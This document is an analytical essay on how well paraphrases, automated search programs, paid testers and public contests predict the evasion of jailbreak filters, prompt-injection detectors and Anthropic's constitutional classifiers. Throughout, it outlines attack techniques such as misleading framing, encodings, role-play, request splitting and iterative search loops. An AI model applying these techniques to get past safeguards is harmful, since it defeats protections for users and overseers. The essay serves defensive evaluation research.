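In one successful attack on the injury filter, a character promises to text about the weather if he wounds somebody, and the next sentence reports a text about snow. A paraphrase might change the names and replace the snow with a football score, but it would keep the prearranged signal because GPT-3 was told to preserve the key events. Such paraphrases are a useful test of whether the classifier has learned to recognize these signals or has only memorized the one about snow.

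But rewording that story is unlikely to produce the idea behind another successful attack, in which a dark patch spreads across a character's trouser leg. Paraphrasing produces more examples of the original writers' ideas, so the number of ideas still depends on those writers. Ziegler told Filan that the contractors had used only a handful of strategies. The blatant failure came from a researcher who approached the task differently.

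The team tried to get new ideas by training a language model to write texts on which two classifiers disagreed. Its output was repetitive, and many of the disagreements were false alarms rather than missed injuries.

How much a paraphrase weakens a defence depends on what the defence looks for. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?*, Maiorano (2026) tested a simple chatbot filter that refuses any message matching one of eight patterns, such as well-known jailbreak phrases. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote five paraphrases of each attack, with instructions to keep the intent but avoid the original trigger words.

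| Attack | Originals blocked | Paraphrases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 20% (4 of 20) | 5% (5 of 100) |
| Attempts to extract the chatbot's hidden instructions | 25% (2 of 8) | 0% (0 of 40) |

The samples are small, and five paraphrases of one attack are not independent tests. Maiorano checked only 15 of the study's 300 paraphrases to see whether they had kept their intent, and any that had become harmless would exaggerate the fall in detection. Still, a filter that looks for particular phrases is unlikely to catch text from a paraphraser told to avoid them. The filter caught only 20% of the jailbreaks before anyone reworded them, which may be more striking than the fall.

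The study also concludes, correctly, that usage limits resist paraphrasing, but this is because they don't depend on wording. When the test software sent messages quickly, a limit of five requests per second blocked nearly all of them, regardless of wording. When it slowed down, the same limit blocked none, original or paraphrased. Such a limit restricts how fast an evader can try new wordings but doesn't affect which ones work.

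Paraphrasing had the opposite effect on a defence that also looks for an attack's general strategy. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that checks each message in two steps. It first compares the message with about 2,400 known jailbreak prompts. If none is similar enough, a language model compares the message with summaries of attack strategies from 30 research papers. The guardrail also checks the chatbot's answer.

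To test it, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini replace words in 1,440 jailbreak prompts with synonyms. The model reworded each prompt until it no longer resembled the known ones, for up to 20 rounds. The percentages below are shares of all 1,440 prompts.

| Stage | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Got past the comparison with known prompts | not reported | 16.1% |
| Got past both input checks | 6.9% | 3.3% |
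| Also made the chatbot misbehave | 4.9% | 1.4% |

Most prompts still resembled known attacks after 20 rounds. The strategy check caught most of the rest, because a jailbreak that relies on role-playing still does so after software swaps its words.

It is less clear why the reworded prompts did worse than the originals. Chang and colleagues suggest that rewording damaged features that had made the attacks work. That fits the results at the last stage, where about 71% of the originals that got past the input checks made the chatbot misbehave, compared with 42% of the reworded prompts. But damage should, if anything, make an attack harder for the input checks to recognize. The strange wording itself may have triggered those checks. The guardrail flagged only 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts, but the researchers did not reword those in the same way, so this result doesn't show whether strange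 wording alone gets a prompt flagged.

Despite the lower rates, paraphrasing could still help an attacker who sent the original first and reworded it only if it failed. About 99 originals and 48 reworded prompts got past the input checks. If no prompt got through in both forms, an attacker who tried both would have succeeded with 147 of the 1,440, or 10.2%. If every prompt that got through reworded also got through in its original form, the rate would stay at 6.9%. The paper doesn't report the overlap. The rewording software also received feedback only from the comparison with known prompts, so it couldn't adapt to the strategy check.

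Attacks succeeded more often when they varied in more than wording. When the target was the same chatbot, the full guardrail caught every attack from four methods that rely on fixed templates or variations on them. It missed 22% of attacks from TAP and 24% from PAIR, two methods in which a language model keeps revising its approach in response to the chatbot's answers. Software can therefore supply some variety if it can change how an attack works, which a paraphraser that has to preserve the original attack cannot do.

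## Prompt-injection detectors attacked by fixed lists, search programs and contestants

Attack software works best when it can check whether an attack succeeded. Ziegler and colleagues couldn't automate that check because no program could reliably tell whether a story still contained an injury. The check is usually simple for prompt injection because the attacker wants an AI agent to do something specific, such as email a certain address. The software only has to see whether the agent did it.

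An AI agent is a language model that can use tools such as a calendar, an inbox or a web browser. Suppose a user asks an agent to list the guests at a meeting, and the agent opens the calendar entry. Anyone who can write in that entry can add instructions, and the agent may follow them because language models can't reliably distinguish a user's request from other text they read during the task. This is called indirect prompt injection. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from a jailbreak, where the user is the attacker and the model only needs to refuse. In indirect prompt injection the user's request is legitimate, so the agent has to ignore the injected instructions and still finish the task.

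A prompt-injection detector is a text classifier that labels a document safe or unsafe before an AI agent acts on it. If the detector flags the document, the system withholds it from the agent. An attack must therefore get past the detector and also make the agent follow its instructions, and wording that helps with one of these may make the other harder.

### A fixed attack and a search against four detectors

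In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, using fixed test sets or weak search programs. Attacks adapted to each defence succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. For example, the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office and travel tasks, reportedly succeeded 2% of the time against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. Attacks found by a search program succeeded 96% of the time.

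Four of the 12 defences were detectors. Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers built on BERT, and their developers trained them on harmless prompts and known attacks. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. The search program attacked them in a loop:

1. The software keeps a pool of earlier attempts and their results.
2. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads some of them and writes eight new attempts.
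3. The software places each attempt in a document, runs the agent, and records what the agent did, whether the detector flagged the text and how confident it was.
4. Another language model scores each attempt from 1 to 10.
5. The new attempts join the pool, and the loop continues for up to 800 queries.

The scores guide the program's search before its first success, which a plain yes or no could not do. TextFooler also uses a classifier's score this way, but this program can rewrite the whole text or try a different approach.

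The next table compares the search with a fixed AgentDojo template that presents the injected instructions as an important message. The success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent carried out the attacker's task. The search used 80 cases, but Nasr and colleagues left out some that were impossible with Protect AI's detector. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed.

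| Detector | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, GPT-5 Mini | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% | 74% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% | 59% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% | 39% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% | 39% |

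With GPT-5 Mini as the agent, the fixed attack never worked, with or without a detector, so these results can't show whether the detectors work. A developer who tested PromptGuard only with GPT-5 Mini could have reported a perfect result, even though PromptGuard made no difference to the search.

With Gemini, the fixed attack was more informative. It correctly identified PIGuard as the most resistant detector, as it did with two other models, but it didn't predict how often PIGuard would fail. The fixed attack had a 0% success rate against PIGuard, while the search succeeded 71% of the time. The fixed-attack rate was also 0% against MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time without the user's request and compares its actions, but the search succeeded against it 89% of the time.

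PIGuard did much better than PromptGuard both in the search and on Waibl and colleagues' equal-share set of jailbreaks, but the two were almost level on their prompts collected from real use. Two detectors are too few to establish which kind of test better predicts real evasion.

#### Results depend on the fixed attack

He and colleagues ran five fixed attacks on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, with 420 test cases for each.

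| Fixed attack | No detector | PromptGuard | PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to ignore earlier instructions | 25.2% | 0% | 4.5% |
| Template from the InjecAgent benchmark | 25.7% | 0% | 5.7% |
| Important message | 27.4% | 20.0% | 0.7% |
| Imitation of a tool's format | 41.9% | 31.2% | 4.3% |
| Imitation of the chat's own formatting | 46.2% | 0.2% | 1.4% |

PromptGuard stopped three of these attacks almost completely and let through most attempts at the other two. Nasr and colleagues happened to choose one of the two it handles badly as their fixed test. If they had used the attack in the first row, they would probably have found a success rate near zero and an even larger contrast with the search. A developer who tested only the first two rows would have ranked PromptGuard above PIGuard, but PIGuard did better against the search and in the other rows where the two differ widely.

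#### What "adaptive" covers

An attacker can adapt to a defence by using knowledge of how it works or by trying again after each failure. Nasr and colleagues separated the two for MELON. Their search program succeeded 76% of the time against one model without any information about the defence, so repeated attempts accounted for most of its success. When they gave the program a full description of MELON, it found inputs that behaved differently in the second run, and its success rate rose to 95%.

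### Attacks that look like office routine

The search tried encodings, misspellings, other languages, unusual file formats and false system messages. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy. The successful inputs they print mostly rely on misleading framing, presenting the attacker's task as a routine step needed before the user's request can go ahead.

Such text is hard to classify because much of it would be harmless in another context. "Please confirm your attendance by email" is ordinary in an invitation. Whether an agent should act on it depends on what the user asked for and who wrote the invitation, and a detector given only the document lacks both facts. According to Nasr and colleagues, the detectors could not flag many of the successful inputs without also flagging many more harmless texts.

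They measured the effect of false alarms by how many tasks an agent could still complete, not by a false positive rate. With Gemini, the agent completed 72 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks without a detector, 70 with PromptGuard, 57 with Model Armor, and 38 with either PIGuard or Protect AI's detector. The most resistant detector therefore prevented the agent from completing nearly half of the tasks it could otherwise do.

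These losses can't be read as false positive rates, because an agent may need several documents for one task. If a detector wrongly flagged 15% of documents and a task needed four, the chance of losing at least one would be 1 − 0.85^4, or 48%, and losing one could stop the task.

Studies also disagree about how many ordinary tasks are lost when PIGuard is used. In He and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B completed 64% of ordinary tasks with PIGuard and 62% without it. The two teams may have set the detector up differently or passed it different pieces of text. Until somebody explains the discrepancy, PIGuard's 71% is hard to interpret, because a threshold that blocks more text of every kind would produce both the lower attack rate and the lost tasks.

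Both teams' results also show that when a detector correctly flags a document, the agent loses the harmless parts too. Under the five fixed attacks, Qwen3-4B completed 44% of users' tasks with no detector, 26% with PromptGuard and 34% with PIGuard. An attacker who only wanted to disrupt the agent's work could do so by triggering the detector.

### The contest

Nasr and colleagues also held an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Contestants saw the user's task and the attacker's task, wrote a text for the agent to come across, and watched the agent's reasoning and tool use. The software reported whether the attack had worked, and human judges settled appeals. Contestants didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence.

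A successful attack earned 5,000 points minus the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, and the shortest successful text in each challenge won $200. This gave people a reason to keep working after their first success. It also favoured short texts, although length matters much less to a real attacker who can fill a whole web page.

The appendix gives detailed results for five defences, two of them detectors. For each defence, contestants attacked several models on a single task, with and without the defence. Surprisingly, the success rate was higher with the detector in nine of the 12 comparisons (two detectors, each tested on six models). On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it.

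The detectors probably didn't help the attackers. A contestant who had beaten the unprotected agent could reuse the same text on the protected one, and anyone who then shortened a winning text added a success with each new version. The number of successes per submission also depends on who entered each challenge and when they gave up. This rate may be useful for describing what happened in a contest, but a developer who relied on it in this one would have concluded that a detector made the agent less safe and removed it.

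### Comparing 69% with 100%

Nasr and colleagues compared human contestants with the search program on 29 scenarios that both had attacked, each a combination of task, model and defence. The search program succeeded in 20 scenarios (69%), while contestants as a group succeeded in all 29.

The human figure pools all contestants' attempts. If each contestant had only a 2% chance of solving a given scenario, and 200 of them worked independently, the chance of at least one solving it would be 1 − 0.98^200, or 98%. The search ran only once per scenario. Its results varied considerably from run to run, and Nasr and colleagues expect repeated runs to help it a lot. If each further run solved a third of the remaining scenarios, four more runs would take the search from 69% to 94%.

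The search program did about as well as the three contestants who attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them solved 75%, about two more scenarios than the program, and the program beat the other two contestants. Those three were presumably among the keenest contestants, so the program's performance was closer to a dedicated individual's than to a typical entrant's.

| | Contestants | Search program |
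|---|---|---|
| Attackers per scenario | Usually fewer than 500 | One run |
| Queries | No common limit | Up to 800 |
| Feedback | The agent's reasoning and actions, and whether the attack worked | The agent's output, scores from another model, and the detector's confidence |
| Requirement in the original test | Complete the attacker's task and the user's | Complete the attacker's task |

The paper finds that people were more efficient than the program, and the best contestant needed as few as 50 queries. But the query limit appears to apply to each person separately. If 300 people make 50 queries each, they make 15,000 in total, nearly 19 times the program's maximum.

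The program had better feedback than the contestants, because it could measure how close it was to getting past a detector that they didn't know existed. Contestants also had to meet a stricter standard during the contest, although Nasr and colleagues dropped the requirement to complete the user's task when they reported the number of successful human attacks. This change may explain why the appendix gives a contest success rate of 0.0% for GPT-5 with Protect AI's detector, even though the paper states that contestants beat every challenge. The rate could also have been rounded down from very few successes among thousands of submissions.

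The choice of scenarios also limits the comparison. The contest used one task for each defence, so the 29 scenarios differ mostly in the model used, and an unusually easy or hard task would affect several results. The researchers picked the tasks themselves and excluded defences that make an agent commit to a plan before it reads any documents, because attacks on these would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios.

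None of this weakens the paper's main claim that the defences can be beaten, because that requires only an example of a successful attack, which Chouldechova and colleagues call an existence proof. Showing that people are better attackers than software requires testing both under equal conditions, but here the people's better results depended on there being many of them.

### Several messages against one

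An earlier study, *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet* (2024), seems to show a much larger human advantage. Li, Han and colleagues hired experienced red-teamers to jailbreak chatbots with four defences, all of them changes to the chatbot itself rather than separate detectors. Up to three people worked independently on each of 240 harmful requests, with 30 minutes each. The researchers compared them with six automated attacks and counted the software as successful on a request if any of the six worked.

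| Defence | Six automated attacks combined | People |
|---|---|---|
| RR | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| LAT | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DERTA | 68.3% | 87.9% |
| CYGNET | 0% (from its developers' own tests) | 70.4% |

The people could send several messages, while every automated attack had to work in one. The people succeeded in 685 of 960 cases, but about 92% of those successes took more than one message, leaving roughly 57 single-message successes, or 6% of all cases. That figure understates what they could have done under the same restriction, since nobody asked them to stop at one message. It is still unclear how much of the gap came from human ingenuity and how much from the extra messages. Attack software that can hold a conversation already existed, but Li and colleagues left it out because its developers had not released the code.

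The comparison was unequal in other ways too. Two of the automated attacks could use the model's internal calculations, which the people couldn't see. The people could adjust the randomness of the chatbot's answers. Their jailbreaks also had to pass a stricter check, in which GPT-4o rejected 6% to 12% of those that human reviewers had accepted. Li and colleagues warn against treating the results as "a one-to-one comparison".

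Even so, the table gives some evidence about prediction. The three defences that the researchers tested with both kinds of attack rank in the same order against software and against people, but the gaps between them are very different. RR and LAT were 1.7 percentage points (four requests) apart against software and 24 points apart against people. CYGNET looked the best of all in its developers' automated tests, yet people beat it more often than they beat RR.

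Li and colleagues also found that successful jailbreaks took an average of 13.9 minutes against RR, which people beat least often, and 17.3 minutes against LAT, which they beat much more often. Unlike Ziegler and colleagues' time to failure, these averages exclude time spent on requests that people failed to jailbreak, so they are a poor measure of how much work a defence creates for attackers.

### When automation appears to win

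*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Pearce and colleagues, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion from Nasr and colleagues. The paper analyses 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users of Crucible, a website where people practise attacking language models. In many of the site's 30 challenges, the user has to get a model to reveal a hidden piece of text. The unit of analysis is one user's work on one challenge.

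| Approach | User-challenge pairs | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated only | 160 | 76.9% |
| Automated and manual | 187 | 63.1% |
| Manual only | about 6,300 | 47.6% |

The first two rows together give the paper's headline figure for automation, 69.5%. Users didn't report whether they had used software, so Mulla and colleagues inferred it from their behaviour. They first counted a session as automated if it had more than 1,000 requests, or more than 40 in a minute, and as manual if it had ten or fewer. They then trained a classifier on these labels, and it passed likely cases of automation to two language models. They labelled a session automated if either model judged it to be.

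The number of attempts therefore helped to determine the label, and it also affects the chance of success. Someone who gave up after three tries was counted as a manual failure. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8.0. Some of the 22-percentage-point gap must reflect persistence, and some probably reflects skill, since people who can write attack software may also know more about language models. Comparing users who spent similar time on a challenge would have been more informative.

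The result is also less clear because some cases mixed automated and manual work. If a user's software failed and the user then solved the challenge by hand, the success still counted as automated. Mulla and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably labels some manual sessions as automated too.

The individual challenges provide better evidence for automation, because comparing users on the same challenge removes differences in difficulty. Automation had a higher success rate than manual work on most of them. On two challenges, about half of the people who used software succeeded, and nobody working by hand did. But only 33 and 26 people attempted those two, and on several others the comparison depends entirely on a single automated success.

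Successful manual users were 5.2 times faster at the median. The paper notes that this figure is biased because people don't write programs for challenges they can solve in two minutes, so nearly all the easy successes are manual.

### Thousands of attacks and few techniques

Automated attackers can produce many successful attacks, and developers often use them to train the next model. A study by He and colleagues tested whether the attacker with more successes provides better training data. Two published programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. Each program trains a language model to write injections by rewarding it when one works. PISmith found 7,132 successful attacks, covering 69% of the tasks, and RL-Hammer found 4,282, covering 33%.

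The researchers then retrained Qwen3-4B on each collection and tested the retrained models with three new attacks, one fixed and two adaptive. They repeated the experiment with a second model and a second training method. The table shows how many of the 40 tasks the most successful of the three attacks worked on. The last column is for their new program, described below.

| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
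|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards for good outcomes | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct behaviour | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, rewards for good outcomes | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, copying correct behaviour | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. Only the first difference is large, and with 40 tasks even that could just about be due to chance. The others are one or two tasks. On Llama-8B, the two collections were almost the same size (1,783 attacks and 1,671). The safest reading is that PISmith's extra successes brought no visible benefit, which is still surprising for a collection two thirds larger. Zorz (2026) points out in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that the researchers chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the rates are for tasks already known to be vulnerable.

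This is probably because the programs repeat themselves. Once a program finds a technique that works, such as pretending that the user's task is already complete, it earns the same reward for using it again. Both programs include a measure to encourage variety, but these measures respond to differences in wording rather than technique. RL-Hammer's developers reported that their program satisfied its measure by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

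To measure techniques instead, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, then condensed the descriptions into a list of basic techniques. Another model rated from 0 to 1 how well that list explained a set of unfamiliar attacks. The score should keep rising if a program keeps finding relevant techniques. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.2, and PISmith's stagnated or fell after the early stages of training.

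Their own program, PIPETTE, earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique not yet on the list. Its score reached about 0.6, and retraining on its attacks gave the strongest defence in all four set-ups. PIPETTE also found the most attacks (8,299 on Qwen3-4B), so quantity could explain part of its advantage. But it found only 16% more than PISmith, while successful attacks on the retrained model fell from 19 to 8. Variety is therefore the more plausible cause, although the programs also differed in other ways.

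*AutoPI* (2026) similarly argues for judging an automated red-teamer by how many distinct kinds of injection it can make work, as well as by its success rate. Repetition also weakens a test set, because seven thousand versions of one trick measure only how a detector handles that trick.

#### Weak searches

He and colleagues also retrained agents with their full method, which teaches them to check whether each planned action serves the user's request. Searches with about 250 attempts per task then succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. A detector that reads only the document can't make this check, because it doesn't see the user's request or the planned action.

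However, the attacker in these searches was a small language model with four billion parameters. On undefended Llama-8B, a search of the same general kind as Nasr and colleagues' succeeded on only 17.5% of the tasks, and Meta SecAlign lowered that to 12.5%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro writing the attacks, Nasr and colleagues reached 100% on a larger undefended Llama model and 96% on the corresponding version of Meta SecAlign. The small model may also have been too limited to carry out some of the attackers' tasks. Adaptive tests can be weak, so a low success rate is little evidence of a strong defense unless the same attacker does well against an undefended system.

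### AI attackers and people in 2026

OpenAI has since trained a much stronger attacker. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that learned to write injections by attacking a varied group of other models while they learned to resist it. The attacker can test an attack on its target, study the response and revise the attack before submitting it.

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human red-teamers on scenarios from a public contest. GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did better when it could query the target, and GPT-Red did better still. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and people in 13%.

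The figure for people is surprisingly low, given how well contestants had done as a group. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the contest, which had 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Contestants had to make the attack work and hide it from the user, and they broke every model. For a later benchmark, the organizers kept 2,679 successful attacks, up to nine for each combination of model and scenario. Contestants must therefore have broken at least 298 of at most 533 combinations, or at least about 56%.

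The 13% can't measure what the whole group could do across the contest. It may be an average over people or attempts, or the comparison may have used a model that was harder to attack. People submitted 67,634 attacks for judging, and 8,648 of them succeeded, which is also 13%, though that may be a coincidence. Those successes are 3% of all 271,588 attempts, which include attacks that people tried out but didn't submit.

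Nasr and colleagues' 100% and OpenAI's 13% therefore probably measure human ability in very different ways, since a crowd's best result is much higher than its average. The two comparisons alone don't show that software overtook people between 2025 and 2026. The result for GPT-5.5 is more informative, because it matched people with one attempt and no feedback. An AI attacker now appears to be at least as good as a typical contestant. To find out whether it has caught up with a crowd, researchers would need to pool many independent runs of GPT-Red and give people and software the same target and number of attempts.

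People still had more to find when that contest ended, because successes against each model rose roughly in a straight line with the number of attempts and showed no sign of levelling off. A few skilled contestants produced a disproportionate share of the successes, so another contest with the same number of entrants could produce quite different success rates.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, helped analyse the contest. It considers such events a better way to measure how well defences will withstand real adversaries, who tailor their attacks to the target. But contestants could read the conversation before they wrote their attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues say real attackers usually know much less, and they treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability to a single injected text, not as an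 estimate of how often real attacks occur.

Developers who want to find as many weaknesses as possible can use both people and software. *Render Before Reading* (2026) studied a defence that shows text to the model as an image. Seven expert red-teamers worked for a total of 144 hours, at a cost of about $20,000. Of their 2,894 attacks, 386 succeeded against at least one model, or about 22 minutes and $52 per success. For the banking tasks, the researchers combined the human attacks with automated ones and tried every attack on all six models. An attack that a person wrote for one model could therefore count against another, which a separate success rate for each attacker would have missed.

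## A chatbot safeguard tested with generated prompts, paid testers and the public

Anthropic has tested one series of classifiers with generated prompts, invited testers and members of the public. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers meant to stop people from getting a chatbot to explain how to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The possible attacker here is the user, unlike in prompt injection.

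The researchers were mainly concerned about universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that get detailed answers to nearly every dangerous question in a subject. A novice who wants to make a weapon needs correct help with many steps, so one answer is of limited use.

### From written rules to training examples

The system has two classifiers. One reads what the user sends. The other scores the chatbot's answer as the chatbot writes it and cuts it off if the score passes a threshold.

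Language models wrote most of the training examples:

1. The researchers draw up a "constitution", which lists the kinds of content to block and the kinds to allow. For chemical weapons, ways to acquire restricted chemicals are on the first list and school chemistry is on the second.
2. A language model with no training in refusing requests writes questions about every item on both lists, and then answers to them. Another model removes any refusals that slipped in.
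3. Software turns each example into many by translating it, paraphrasing it or recasting it in the style of a known jailbreak, sometimes with several changes at once.
4. The classifiers train on the results, together with a pool of ordinary harmless messages.

The augmentation in the third step works because a forbidden question is still forbidden when translated into another language. Classifiers trained with more kinds of augmentation generally caught more attacks. The list of allowed content improved detection by more than 40%. A classifier that recognizes harmless chemistry can use a lower threshold without blocking too much harmless content.

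### Three tests of different systems

| | Bounty programme | Generated test | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Early prototype | Later version | Demonstration system |
| Questions | 10, on all four kinds of weapon | 10, on chemical weapons | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Attackers | 183 active participants over two months | Software, about 10,000 prompts | 339 participants over seven days |
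| Estimated hours | 4,720 | – | 3,700 |
| Result | No universal jailbreak | 4.4% of attacks succeeded | One universal jailbreak |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | Not published |
| Extra computing cost | High, but no figure published | 23.7% | Not published |

Anthropic ran the bounty first, inviting 405 of 800 applicants and offering up to $15,000 for a strategy that got the chatbot to answer all ten questions. Software scored each answer for detail, and an answer counted if it earned at least half as many points as one from an unguarded model. Participants learned which of their answers had passed and could usually resubmit once. The researchers estimated the hours participants spent from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% range of 3,242 to 7,417.

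None of the 85 eligible reports contained answers to all ten questions, though nine contained answers to more than six. When the researchers required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report contained answers to more than five. In many of the best reports, testers had exploited the grading by rewording a question until it sounded harmless, or by obtaining a very long answer that happened to mention some of the right things. Sharma and colleagues argue that such answers would have been much less useful to someone trying to make a weapon.

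One report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on a programming error that let the chatbot continue its answer briefly after the classifier had flagged it. Testing the classifier alone with generated prompts would not have exposed that error.

The prototype's resistance is weak evidence of how well a usable product would resist attack, because the prototype refused nearly half of ordinary traffic. For the generated test, the researchers built new classifiers from a smaller model, with different rules, more training data and more kinds of augmentation. The attack software combined published jailbreaks, methods that staff had discovered, and changes such as ciphers and translation. The researchers discarded prompts that didn't work even on an unguarded model. Of the remaining attacks, 86% succeeded when the chatbot had only its own safety training, and 4.4% succeeded after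 the researchers added the classifiers.

The test included 5,681 prompts with attack styles absent from the training augmentation. The paper reports the 4.4% figure for these prompts, while Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a web page about the same work, reports it for all 10,000. In either case, the researchers had chosen the classifiers' thresholds to catch as many attacks as possible in their own jailbreak dataset, which probably made the result look slightly better.

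Refusals rose by about 19 across 5,000 conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant. The increase was larger for chemistry, where the classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of users' conversations and 26% of a set of very difficult questions.

The public challenge ran from February 3 to 10, 2025. No one passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants then did. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak and another had a borderline case. It paid the four a total of $55,000. The company's chart lists 339 people as having passed the first question, so the count of participants may leave out everyone who failed it.

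### What the generated test could have predicted

These three tests can't show how well the generated test predicted people's success at evading the safeguard. The paid testers attacked a prototype before the generated test, and the later version differed from it in almost every component. The generated test and the public challenge are easier to compare because both concerned chemical weapons, but Anthropic doesn't say on its page whether they used the same classifiers.

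A developer who saw the 4.4% average would have expected some attacks to work and most to fail, but would have learned almost nothing about universal jailbreaks. If success on each question were independent, the chance of one strategy getting answers to all eight would be 0.044^8, or about one in 70 billion. If a strategy that worked on one question always worked on the rest, 4.4% of strategies would be universal. The more relevant result was that no attack style in the generated test got answers to all ten questions. This would have suggested that universal jailbreaks were rare or absent, yet the public found one within a week.

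The successful participants mostly used encodings, role-play, innocent words substituted for dangerous ones, and false instructions. In the terms used for other classifiers, these are encoding, misleading framing and coded meaning. Sharma and colleagues had anticipated most of this, since their generated attacks included ciphers and their instructions to the classifier that read users' messages mentioned role-play and substituted words. The generated test covered the right families of attack, but it failed because people found versions within those families that worked better than the ones the software had tried.

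They also had help that the software lacked. Participants could see from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough, and then revise their prompts. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could only check an answer by trying to follow it. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week and took no action against people who repeatedly triggered them. Two days in, it announced prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, which may have attracted more effort.

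Rerunning old human attacks would not have predicted the public challenge any better than the generated test did, because a fixed test set lacks the adaptation that made the challenge harder. Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the bounty prompts, and only 16% worked even on an unguarded model, probably because people had changed the questions so much. The chatbot's safety training lowered the success rate to 14%, and the prototype classifiers lowered it to 0.5%. The classifiers therefore stopped about 96% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, close to the 95% that the later version stopped in the generated test.

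The two human tests also don't show that the prototype was stronger. If people need an average of 3,700 hours to find a universal jailbreak, as the single success in the challenge suggests, they would find none in 4,720 hours about 28% of the time.

#### Does only a universal jailbreak count?

During the challenge, the software developer Simon Willison objected to the goal of a single universal jailbreak. He argued that a strategy that worked on some of the questions would still reveal a worrying gap.

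Sharma and colleagues defend their goal with a simple model of a process in which every step must succeed. They assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with full information and 50% of the time with partial information. Based on the best bounty hunter's results, they also assume that an attacker gets full information for 60% of steps and partial information for the rest. The average chance per step is then

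0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

The chance of completing all ten steps of a process is 0.95^10, or 60%, with an unguarded model and 0.77^10, or 7%, with the guarded one. The ratio between the two chances grows with the number of steps. But these figures apply only if the novice gets one try at each step and has no other source of information. Someone who could repeat a failed step would lose much less from partial answers, which supports Willison's objection. Reporting the number of questions answered, as the researchers did for the bounty, satisfies both sides.

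### Newer classifiers and further bounties

Further testing exposed two weaknesses in the original design. Attackers could split a request into harmless-looking pieces, or get the chatbot to answer in coded language that seemed innocent when read without the question. But such disguises also make the chatbot less useful to the attacker. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that two of these attacks reduced a chatbot's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other.

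Their main remedy was an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the question. To save money, they then put a cheaper classifier in front of it to screen all traffic and pass on only suspicious exchanges. In the final version, this first screen is a probe, a very small classifier that reads the chatbot's activations. Bounty hunters tried to get each system to answer eight questions. A jailbreak counted as "high-risk" if it got the chatbot to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and as universal if it got answers to all eight.

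| System | High-risk jailbreaks | Queries | Jailbreaks per million queries | Universal jailbreaks | Relative computing cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 0 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

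Participants reported spending an average of 27 hours on each of the four universal jailbreaks in the first row. The public's success in February 2025 was evidently not due to luck.

The final system has the lowest rate, but that rate is based on one success in about 1,736 hours of work. If the system were no better than the one in the first row, testers would find at most one high-risk jailbreak in 198,000 queries about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight high-risk jailbreaks in 993,000 queries, less than half the first system's rate, which is stronger evidence of progress.

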